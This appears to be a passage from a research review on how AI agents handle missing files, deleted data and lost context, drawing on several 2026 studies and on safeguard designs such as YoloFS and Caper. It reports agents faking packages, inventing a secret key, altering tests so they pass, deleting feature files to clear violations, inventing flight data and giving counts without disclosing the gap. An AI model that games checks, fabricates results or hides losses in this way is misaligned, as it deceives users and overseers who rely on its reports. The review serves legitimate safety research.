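An agent can then treat what it made up as data. In *Fidelity Collapses with Table Size, Not Turn Count*, Hoang (2026) studied a commercial assistant that finds flights people can book with airline points. In the version that passed search results through the model, the assistant sometimes skipped the search, so the model had no flights to show.

In one such session, the user asked for flights from London to Rome and then for those under 10,800 points. The search would have found 27 such flights, all at 7,500 points. The model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, listed two flights that were not in the search data, BA234 for 10,000 points and VS123 for 9,500. The user then asked for morning departures, for flights with at least two seats, and for the cheapest one. For five more turns, the model filtered and repeated the flights it had made up.

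Hoang examined 1,306 replies containing a table. The model garbled flight numbers in 25 of them, but it invented a whole table only when it hadn't received the real one. Hoang didn't count replies without a table, so the count doesn't measure how often the model reported that it had no results.

The assistant's prompt was partly to blame because its examples had taught the model to answer without searching. After Hoang corrected the prompt, the model still invented tables in 19 replies where it had no search results. These tables averaged only 1.4 flights.

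The company's current version sends search results straight to the screen, so a skipped search produces an empty table. Hoang regards this as a visible failure that prompts the user to try again. An empty table is better than a false flight number, but a user could also conclude that no flights exist. Agents can make the same mistake by treating missing data as an empty set. If an agent counts the errors in `logs/old` with a command that hides its own error messages, it may get 0 whether the logs contain no errors or the folder is gone. The agent could then report, without inventing anything, that there were no errors that night.

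In *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (Matter, 2026), the missing item was much harder to overlook. Agents had to set up software projects and get their tests to pass. Each project needed a package, a library of ready-made code, that the agent had no legitimate way to obtain. One package, for example, was on a company's private server, so any attempt to install it failed. Agents could pass the tests only by faking the package or altering the tests.

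Qwen3.5-Plus and GPT-5.6 Luna each did this in all 16 of their runs without special instructions. In an earlier trial with a different harness, a test needed a secret key that wasn't in the project. The agent searched for the key, tried to guess it, and then invented one. It also changed the test's expected answer to match the invented key.

These agents had seen the installation fail, so they had good evidence that the real package was missing. Writing a stand-in is also a normal programming technique, and a developer might accept one that came with a clear note. Matter's counts depend on whether the tests passed, so they don't show how many agents told the user about the stand-in.

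### Answers that come with a warning

*TrustDABench* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) did record whether agents disclosed the gap. Eight models used tools to run code and answer questions about spreadsheets and other data files. For one part of the test, the researchers removed a file, a column or some values, or added contradictory data, so that the data no longer supported an answer. Human experts checked the altered files.

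A model scored 1 if it declined to answer or asked for clarification and gave the right reason. It scored 0.5 if it mentioned the problem but still gave a speculative or substitute answer, and 0 if it gave no valid warning. The best model, GPT-5.5, averaged 24 percent across two collections of questions. On the first, it declined 13 percent of the time, answered with a warning 20 percent of the time, and gave no valid warning 67 percent of the time. Claude Sonnet 5 declined 11 percent of the time and answered with a warning 9 percent.

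These scores understate how well the models handled missing information, because contradictory data was much harder for them. The eight models averaged 16.5 percent when information was missing and 0.5 percent when it conflicted. Models more often declined when a column was missing, and more often answered with a warning when a file was missing. The researchers inspected the cases in the first collection that lacked a valid refusal and found that in 74.8 percent the model answered without mentioning the problem. In some of the others, the model recognised the problem but answered anyway.

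Agents did much better on a simpler request. In *Agent Meltdowns*, Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5 to open a nonexistent local file in 72 runs across four harnesses. They recorded only five false or unsupported claims of at least medium severity. In 53 cases, the agent looked through files outside its task, which may be a privacy problem but isn't invention. The user wanted the file itself, so the agent had no larger task to complete with a substitute.

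### Losses in a summary the model wrote

The most important limit of these experiments is that the agents hadn't destroyed the evidence. Mohammadi and colleagues removed the numbers before their agents started work. Matter used packages that had never been available, and Hoang's assistant had failed to fetch the data.

An agent that caused the loss itself might behave better or worse. If its `rm` command is still in the context, it can explain the missing file and may stop sooner. But it may have read part of the file, which would make a convincing substitute easier to write. Being honest would also require it to report its own mistake.

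Compaction is a closer comparison, because the model can write the summary that loses the information. In *Facts as First-Class Objects*, Zahn and Chana (2026) gave Claude 2,000 facts about how strongly various compounds act on their targets. They had it compress these from 111,000 characters to about 3,000, then asked it for 20 of the values. Claude gave 8 correctly and said it didn't have the information for the other 12.

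This is good evidence that a model doesn't have to fill a gap with an invented answer, even a gap it helped to create. But twelve lost values are too few to establish that it never does. A model that invented an answer one time in five would still have about a 7 percent chance of inventing none in twelve such questions. The test also made honesty easy, since each question asked for a single value and Claude had no other work to finish. In the compaction test by Tirmazi and colleagues, by contrast, the model could answer only yes or no.

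Zahn and Chana found a less reassuring result when nobody asked about the lost information. They scattered 20 project decisions, such as a rule to retry a failed request seven times instead of the usual three, through an 88-turn conversation. On average, 91 percent of the decisions survived one round of compaction, 62 percent two, and 46 percent three. They report that the model kept working with full confidence and broke the rules it had lost.

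When a model forgets a rule, nothing looks obviously missing. A program that retries three times still runs, so a model that has lost a rule requiring seven retries can write the usual three without looking for the rule. In the log folder example, an agent asked for the exact record that caused the crash might admit that it doesn't have it, but an agent asked only to "add a suitable test" might choose a typical bad date without considering that a real one had existed.

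### Deleted output that agents could read again

Agents can lose a lot of their context and still finish their work. In *The Hidden Costs of Forgetting*, Vallecillos-Ruiz, Bouzenia and colleagues (2026) ran two agents, Mini-SWE-agent and Trae agent, on 100 tasks from SWE-bench, both with the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The researchers deleted between a quarter and all of the old tool output from the context, but kept the two most recent steps.

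Only one of the 14 combinations of agent and deletion method solved significantly fewer tasks than normal. With all the old output deleted, Mini-SWE-agent solved 69 tasks, down from its normal average of 72.6, and its typical run was 19 percent longer. Trae agent solved 70, down from 74.6, but its typical run was 73 percent longer, and 29 runs reached the limit of 200 steps.

The files were still on disk, so the agents could read them again, and they often did. The researchers chose at random which outputs to delete, so the deleted and surviving outputs can be compared fairly. When the researchers deleted half of the outputs, Trae agent later reread 27 percent of the deleted ones and 9 percent of those still in its context. Across all such comparisons, agents reread deleted material 1.5 to 5 times as often as surviving material. They reread surviving material about as often as agents with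 complete contexts did.

Deletion therefore caused much of the rereading. How much the agents' success depended on rereading is less clear. Agents never went back to most of the deleted output, so they may not have needed it, and the researchers didn't run a version in which the files disappeared as well.

In another version, the researchers deleted output before the agent could see it. When they deleted all tool output this way, Trae agent solved no tasks and Mini-SWE-agent solved 14. Rereading couldn't help, because the new output was deleted too, but these agents had also never seen the original output.

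A comparison at 50 percent is more informative. Under one method, each output had an even chance of disappearing whole, so an agent that read a file again might get a complete copy. Under the other, every output lost a random half of its tokens, even when the agent reread the file. Trae agent solved 73 tasks under the first method and 29 under the second. This gap would be expected if rereading were important. Another possible cause, the researchers suggest, is that the agent sometimes mistook the fragments for damaged files and tried to repair them. The gap was much smaller for Mini-SWE-agent, which solved 72 tasks under the first method and 65 under the second.

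The agents were probably resilient partly because the original files were available, though the experiment doesn't prove this. An agent that has deleted the only copy of `logs/old` can't recover this way.

### Why agents invent instead of admitting a loss

One explanation is that agents don't notice that anything is missing. This fits the lost project decisions, and it may fit some of the spreadsheet answers that didn't mention missing data. It can't explain the fake packages, because those agents had seen the installation fail. An agent probably has to notice that something is missing before it can say so, but it may notice and still not say so.

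Another explanation is that the model fills the gap with information from training. Mohammadi and colleagues had seven families of models update a project to a new version of Pydantic, a popular Python library, without access to the project's files. In 32 of 36 trials, the models passed the same 53 of 79 tests. When the researchers changed the library's names to make information from training less useful, the models passed the same 24 tests in 66 of 70 trials. Different models evidently learned much the same things in training. When only some of the names had changed, the models often mixed names from training with the new ones in a single file.

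Training can therefore explain what an agent writes in place of a missing file, and for a popular library the result will often be right. But an agent can also invent a file without having learned its contents. No model could have learned the random numbers in `secret.py`, and Haiku still created the missing files in three of its eight trials.

The third explanation is pressure to complete the task. Matter tested it most directly by changing the instructions. The table gives the number of runs out of 16 in which each model got the tests to pass by faking the package or altering the tests.

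| What the researcher added | Qwen3.5-Plus | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16 | 16 |
| A tool for reporting problems | 16 | 16 |
| A general policy against cheating | 16 | 16 |
| The general policy and the tool | 16 | 5 |
| A policy that also forbids stand-in packages | 14 | 3 |
| That policy and the tool | 2 | 0 |
| A ban in the main prompt, with an instruction to stop and explain | 3 | 0 |
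| That prompt and the tool, with the run ending after a report | 0 | 0 |

Neither model used the reporting tool when it came without a rule. A ban in the main prompt greatly reduced Qwen's faking, but its other 13 runs continued to the 60-step limit. With the ban, the tool and an automatic end to the run, Qwen reported failure in 15 of 16 runs. An agent may need to know both that a substitute is unacceptable and that it is allowed to stop.

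In a milder change, Matter asked agents to report whether the tests passed instead of making them pass. The agents faked the package in all 24 runs under each wording. So if pressure is the cause, it doesn't come only from an explicit demand for success. It could come from training that rewards guessing over admitting ignorance, as Kalai and colleagues argue, but Matter didn't vary the models' training.

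Once a rule is in place, the wording of a harness's prompt does seem to affect how often the model breaks it. In Repo2Run, another harness for setting up projects, Qwen got the tests to pass in 13 of 16 runs despite the ban and the reporting tool. The number fell to zero after Matter replaced the prompt with one that emphasized passing tests less and also removed a reminder about the tests after each step.

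These results could also mean that the agents had misunderstood what the user would accept, and a ban might work by correcting that misunderstanding without reducing any pressure. Some of the agents' written reasoning suggests otherwise. One agent recalled the rule against stand-ins but decided to write the package anyway, calling this "the expected environment setup, not a test workaround." That may not have been its real reason, but it had read the rule.

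None of the three explanations accounts for the difference between Opus and Haiku. Both had the same task, harness and missing files, and neither had a way to get the numbers. Opus reported that it was blocked in all eight trials, while Haiku did so in only one. The difference may come from general ability or from how Anthropic trained each model to handle a task it can't finish, and the experiment can't separate the two.

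## Experiments that show the agent what its commands changed

If agents overlook losses because destructive commands return almost no information, they should notice more losses when given a list of each command's effects. Zhong and colleagues tested this directly. Other researchers have told agents what had been deleted, checked summaries for missing facts, or warned agents that data were unreliable. The extra information usually helped, but agents often saw a change and misjudged it.

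### Eleven commands with hidden damage

Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a filesystem that sits between the agent and the real disk and holds back every change until the user accepts it. After each command, it takes a snapshot and gives the agent a summary of the files that the command created, modified or deleted. The agent can return to any earlier snapshot. If the agent had run `rm -rf logs/old` on YoloFS, the filesystem would have reported the deletion, and the logs would still have existed.

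The researchers then wrote 11 small projects. In each one, the user asks the agent to run a routine command, such as one that formats the source code, and the command also does damage that its name doesn't suggest. The formatter, for example, deletes documentation. In eight projects, the agent could have found the damage by reading scripts, though sometimes only by following a chain of three or more scripts. In the other three, a compiled program did the damage. The agent was Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.6, and nobody told it to look for damage.

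Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in 10 of the 11 projects. In the remaining project, it decompiled the program and asked the user before going ahead. Copilot, using the same model, also let it happen in 10 and asked in one. Codex asked for permission every time, but only to run the command outside its sandbox, which limits the files a command can touch. It didn't mention the damage, so a user would have had little reason to refuse.

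With YoloFS, Claude Code detected and reversed the damage in 8 of the 11 projects. After the formatter ran, the agent saw that two documents were gone and two source files had changed. It inspected the changes, restored the previous snapshot, and only then read the script, which it could have read before running. In another project, a compiled program meant to check code for faults deleted two files. The agent remarked that this was "unusual for a linting tool" and restored the previous snapshot.

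This comparison is the most direct evidence that agents overlook losses partly because nothing shows them what was lost. The model and the commands were the same in both conditions, and the agent noticed eight of the losses only when it had the list.

### Changes the agent saw and accepted

In the other three projects, the agent saw the damage and left it in place. A deployment script copied the source code to a staging folder and then deleted the original folder. The agent noted the deletion but treated it as a normal part of deployment. An installation script replaced two settings files with production defaults, and the agent called the new contents "safe and expected for a dependency installation." In the third project, a program meant to validate the settings instead reset them. The agent opened both files and decided the changes were fixes.

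The agent seems to have judged each change by whether it would expect the command to make it. A formatter wouldn't normally delete documents, but an installer might well write settings. A list of changes, like the "missing line" markers in AbsenceBench, shows where something is missing, but not whether anyone needed it. Opening a reset settings file doesn't help much either, because it shows only the new values.

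The deployment case is debatable because a copy of the code survived in the staging folder. In the two settings cases, the snapshot contained the old values, but the agent saw no reason to go back for them. It would probably have accepted the loss of the log folder too.

Zhong and colleagues classify these three cases as correctable by the user, because YoloFS was still holding the changes back. No user reviewed the changes in the experiment. Someone who knew the project would probably spot two reset settings files in a short list, but might not among thousands of changes.

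### What the design can't separate

The projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code. The researchers kept them small to give agents a good chance of discovering the damage, which makes the failures without YoloFS more striking. But their small size also kept the lists very short. In the Claude Code incident of September 2026, a full list would have had about 55,550 entries, most with paths that looked correct.

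In the experiment, hidden side effects of scripts and compiled programs caused all the damage, so the list showed the agent changes it hadn't chosen to make. In many of the 290 public reports, the model instead pursued the wrong goal or widened the task, and a list of its deletions might only have confirmed that its plan had worked. The experiment's tasks also ended soon after the command, so they don't show whether an agent can foresee that it will need a file twenty commands later.

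Agents received the list and the undo function together, so the results don't show the effect of each one separately. With only the list, an agent might notice the damage but be unable to repair it. Having only the undo function might lead an agent to inspect the files more often because it knows that mistakes are reversible. Installing YoloFS also gives the agent instructions for using it, which could suggest that commands sometimes go wrong. Separating these effects would require testing versions with only the list, only the undo function, and only the instructions.

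YoloFS didn't seem to make the agent overcautious. On 112 routine tasks, including deletions and overwrites the user had asked for, the agent succeeded 99 percent of the time with YoloFS and 98 percent without it. The user had specified the change in those requests, though, so the agent had little to misjudge.

### A larger rerun and a second judge

In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) turned projects from the same collection into 102 dangerous tasks. They varied whether the tool deleted or overwrote a file, and how deeply they hid the damage. Each dangerous task had a harmless counterpart with the same request and command. Their agent used a different model, GLM-5.3-Flash, and saw a copy of YoloFS's interface inside Claude Code.

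With YoloFS, 35.3 percent of the dangerous tasks ended in damage, compared with 71.6 percent without any safeguard, but the agent without a safeguard ran in a different harness. Claude Code with its own automatic permission check is a closer comparison, and it left damage in 62.7 percent. Wu and colleagues were testing a rival system, so they had an interest in finding faults with YoloFS, but their 35.3 percent isn't far from the 3 in 11 of the original experiment.

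Whether a run ended in damage depended mostly on whether the agent used the undo function. The agent went back to an earlier snapshot in 66 runs, and 3 of these ended in damage. It never went back in the other 36, and 33 of those ended in damage, even though it had received a summary after every command. Undoing the damage often left the task unfinished, and only 22.5 percent of the tasks ended with the work done and the files intact.

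Their own system, Caper, runs the command in a sandbox and records its effects. Before the changes become permanent, a second model compares this record with the user's request and either accepts the result or blocks it and gives the agent the reason. With Caper, damage fell to 7.8 percent, and the agent safely completed 60.8 percent of the tasks. Caper blocked only 1 percent of the harmless twins. Without the record of effects, the same second model let through more damage (17.6 percent) and blocked 61.8 percent of the twins, because it couldn't distinguish harmless commands from dangerous ones.

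The model must still be capable enough to judge the evidence. When Wu and colleagues used a weaker second model, the record of effects greatly reduced false alarms but did not reduce damage, which was 33.3 percent with the record and 25.5 percent without it.

Another comparison shows that the record must include the old and new text of small files, as it normally does. When the researchers left this text out, the number of damaging overwrites that got through rose from 3 to 10 out of 51, while deletions hardly changed, from 5 to 4. A list of file names is enough to reveal a deletion, but without the text, an overwrite appears only as a change in file size. Unwanted writes are the most common damage in the public reports, so a harness that lists only file names would omit the evidence an agent needs most often.

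Caper's sandbox adds about half a second to each command it allows, and the second model typically takes another three seconds to decide. On a separate benchmark, the average cost per task rose from about 0.6 to 1.9 cents. YoloFS is cheaper because it uses no second model. In a test based on work on the Linux kernel, it was as fast as an ordinary filesystem, except that making more than 100,000 file changes permanent took 3.5 seconds longer.

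Snapshots can also record changes that shell commands make and a harness's own undo log misses. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a harness, OpenDev, that uses them this way.

### Deletions the agent chose

In *Fixed or Deleted?*, Wynter (2026) studied agents that deleted files on purpose. The experiment used 25 pull requests. Each added a small feature but broke at least one of the project's rules, for instance by making database code depend on a web page. The agent had to fix the violation, but it could also make the violation disappear by deleting the file that contained the new feature.

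In one condition, the agent worked alone. In the others, a commercial checker called CodeAssure showed the agent where each violation was and what a repair should achieve. The checker can also report when a file added by the pull request has disappeared, and Wynter ran the agents with this deletion check on and off. The table shows how many of 125 runs ended with the feature removed.

| Model | Agent alone | Checker, deletion check off | Checker, deletion check on |
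|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13 | 19 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 31 | 29 | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 44 | 17 | 0 |

The violations disappeared about as often with the deletion check as without it, so with the check, agents were mostly repairing code they would otherwise have deleted. If success had meant only that the violation was gone, 86 to 100 percent of the runs without the check would have counted as successful. Tests that pass after an agent clears the log folder are misleading in a similar way.

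The check added the judgement that the deletion was a problem, but little new information about the disk, because these agents had issued the deletions themselves. It also gave some of them a second attempt, because an agent got another session only if the checker still had something to report. Fable used a second session in 18 runs with the deletion check and 7 without it, so the extra attempt may explain part of the benefit.

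The checker could make this judgement using the simple rule that a file added by the pull request is probably wanted. No equally simple rule identifies the one log that a later step will need. A project could list folders that agents must not clear, but someone would have to think to include `logs/old` beforehand.

The deletion check raised the average cost of a run by 13 to 42 percent. It doesn't cover changes that leave a file in place. One agent emptied a file without deleting it, and across the whole study, 21 repairs to Python projects kept the file but removed the new behaviour from it. In six of the nine runs that still ended with the feature gone, the checker had correctly reported the deletion, but the agent hadn't restored what was deleted.

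Wynter works for the company that makes the checker and tested only Anthropic models. Excluding repairs that didn't compile or had lost the feature, the deletion check improved the repair rate by 15 percentage points for Haiku and 21 for Sonnet. Fable's 8-point gain could be due to chance.

### Checking a summary against the agent's next steps

During compaction, the missing information could come from the agent's own next steps. Normally the summary replaces the full context at once. Every later step then depends on the summary, so nothing in the agent's behaviour shows what a full context would have led it to do. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Slipstream*, keep the full context a little longer:

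1. When the context reaches a set length, a model starts writing a summary while the agent continues with the full context.
2. By the time the summary is ready, the agent has usually taken two to four more steps.
3. A judge model checks whether the summary contains the facts those steps relied on and supports the same plan.
4. If it does, the summary and the new steps replace the old context. If not, the system repairs the summary first.

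In one example from Chen and colleagues, an agent had three people left to investigate: Tom, Declan and Brian. An ordinary summary mentioned only Declan and Brian, and the agent never returned to Tom, who was the right answer. With the full context, it would have kept checking Tom next, and a judge could have seen that the summary had left him out. Omissions like this caused about 90 percent of the failures that Chen and colleagues traced to compaction.

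In tests on programming and web research with two fairly small models, the method raised the success rate in every setting, by 1.3 to 8.8 percentage points. The largest gains were on programming tasks, where one model's success rate rose from 22.0 to 30.8 percent. Writing the summary in parallel but accepting it unchecked gave no clear improvement in that model's accuracy, so the benefit came from the check.

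The judge accounted for less than 1 percent of the running time. Tasks finished 11 to 40 percent sooner because the agent no longer had to wait for summaries. Running the agent and the summary writer at the same time requires extra computing capacity.

The system applies quasi-option value by postponing an irreversible change until the agent's behaviour reveals some of what it needs, but it waits only a few steps. In the programming tasks, 88 percent of compaction errors first affected the agent's behaviour within three steps, and the method can't catch errors that appear after the switch. If an agent read the crash log and first needed the record twenty steps later, the check would probably come too early to protect the record.

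A summary can also mislead an agent through what it contains. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) finds that in most failed runs after compaction, the agent follows a specific entry in the summary, and that much of the reasoning in summaries has no source in what the agent observed. Omissions may still be common, since an agent may follow a bad entry when the summary lacks the fact that would have contradicted it. But checking only for missing facts would leave the bad entries in place.

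### Data that never reached the agent

Sometimes contents are already missing from a tool's response when it reaches the agent. *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction* (Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan, 2026) audited 15 scientific tools in ToolUniverse, a collection of databases and programs that agents can use, for responses that seemed successful but left something out without any warning. For example, a database might return only the first 1,000 of 10,000 records, and the agent might then describe them as all the records.

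Of the 91 confirmed failures, 52 arose in the databases' APIs, the interfaces programs use to request data. Another 25 arose in wrappers, the code that connects an API to the agent. In one case, a database's website showed how likely each molecule was to kill microbes, but its API left those figures out. In another, the API supplied a field showing which submissions had counted towards a classification, but the wrapper dropped it. The agent generally told the user when access to a tool failed outright, but it often didn't mention incomplete results.

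The researchers built each of their 198 test cases around a suspected gap, so the 91 failures can't be used to estimate a general failure rate. The audit does show that a warning would have to start with the wrapper's developer, who can find out which fields the wrapper drops. An agent that receives ten fields can't tell that there were once eleven. Singh and colleagues propose that tools include machine-readable descriptions of such limits, and that agents carry them through to the final answer. They didn't test this or estimate how much work it would take to keep the descriptions current.

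Agents tend to react to clear signs of failure. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), agents treated an explicit error as a problem in 91.3 percent of trials and a plausible but wrong value as a problem in 58.8 percent. They also reported a problem in 26.8 percent of trials where nothing was wrong. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) finds that an agent honestly reports a failure when told that its tool has failed, and that most of the fabrications measured in the study followed failures that the input did not mention.

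Warnings were much less effective when the agent already had an answer. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) had agents count matching records in a catalogue that sometimes silently ignored part of the request. Their harness could detect this by running further queries. For example, if a catalogue of 400 records ignores a filter for blood samples, it returns a count of 400 both for blood samples and for samples that aren't blood, and these counts can't both be right.

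Seven open models gave a wrong count in 74.0 percent of the faulty runs. They still did so in 70.1 percent when warned that the result had failed a check. The figure fell to 18.2 percent when the prompt also allowed them to answer that the count couldn't be determined, and to 1.7 percent when the harness withheld the number and accepted only counts that had passed the check.

Among stronger models, a warning cut GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of wrong answers from 89.4 to 11.3 percent, but GPT-5.6 Luna's rose from 59.0 to 63.2 percent. These agents could still see the suspect number, whereas a failed tool call usually returns no value to report. An overwritten file is like the suspect number because the agent can still read plausible contents after a warning that something is wrong with them.

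Withholding the number prevented wrong answers but rarely led the models to the correct count. In the faulty runs, the seven open models said the count couldn't be determined 95.8 percent of the time, and their share of correct answers fell from 16.4 to 2.4 percent. When nothing was wrong with the catalogue, their accuracy stayed at 84.9 percent.
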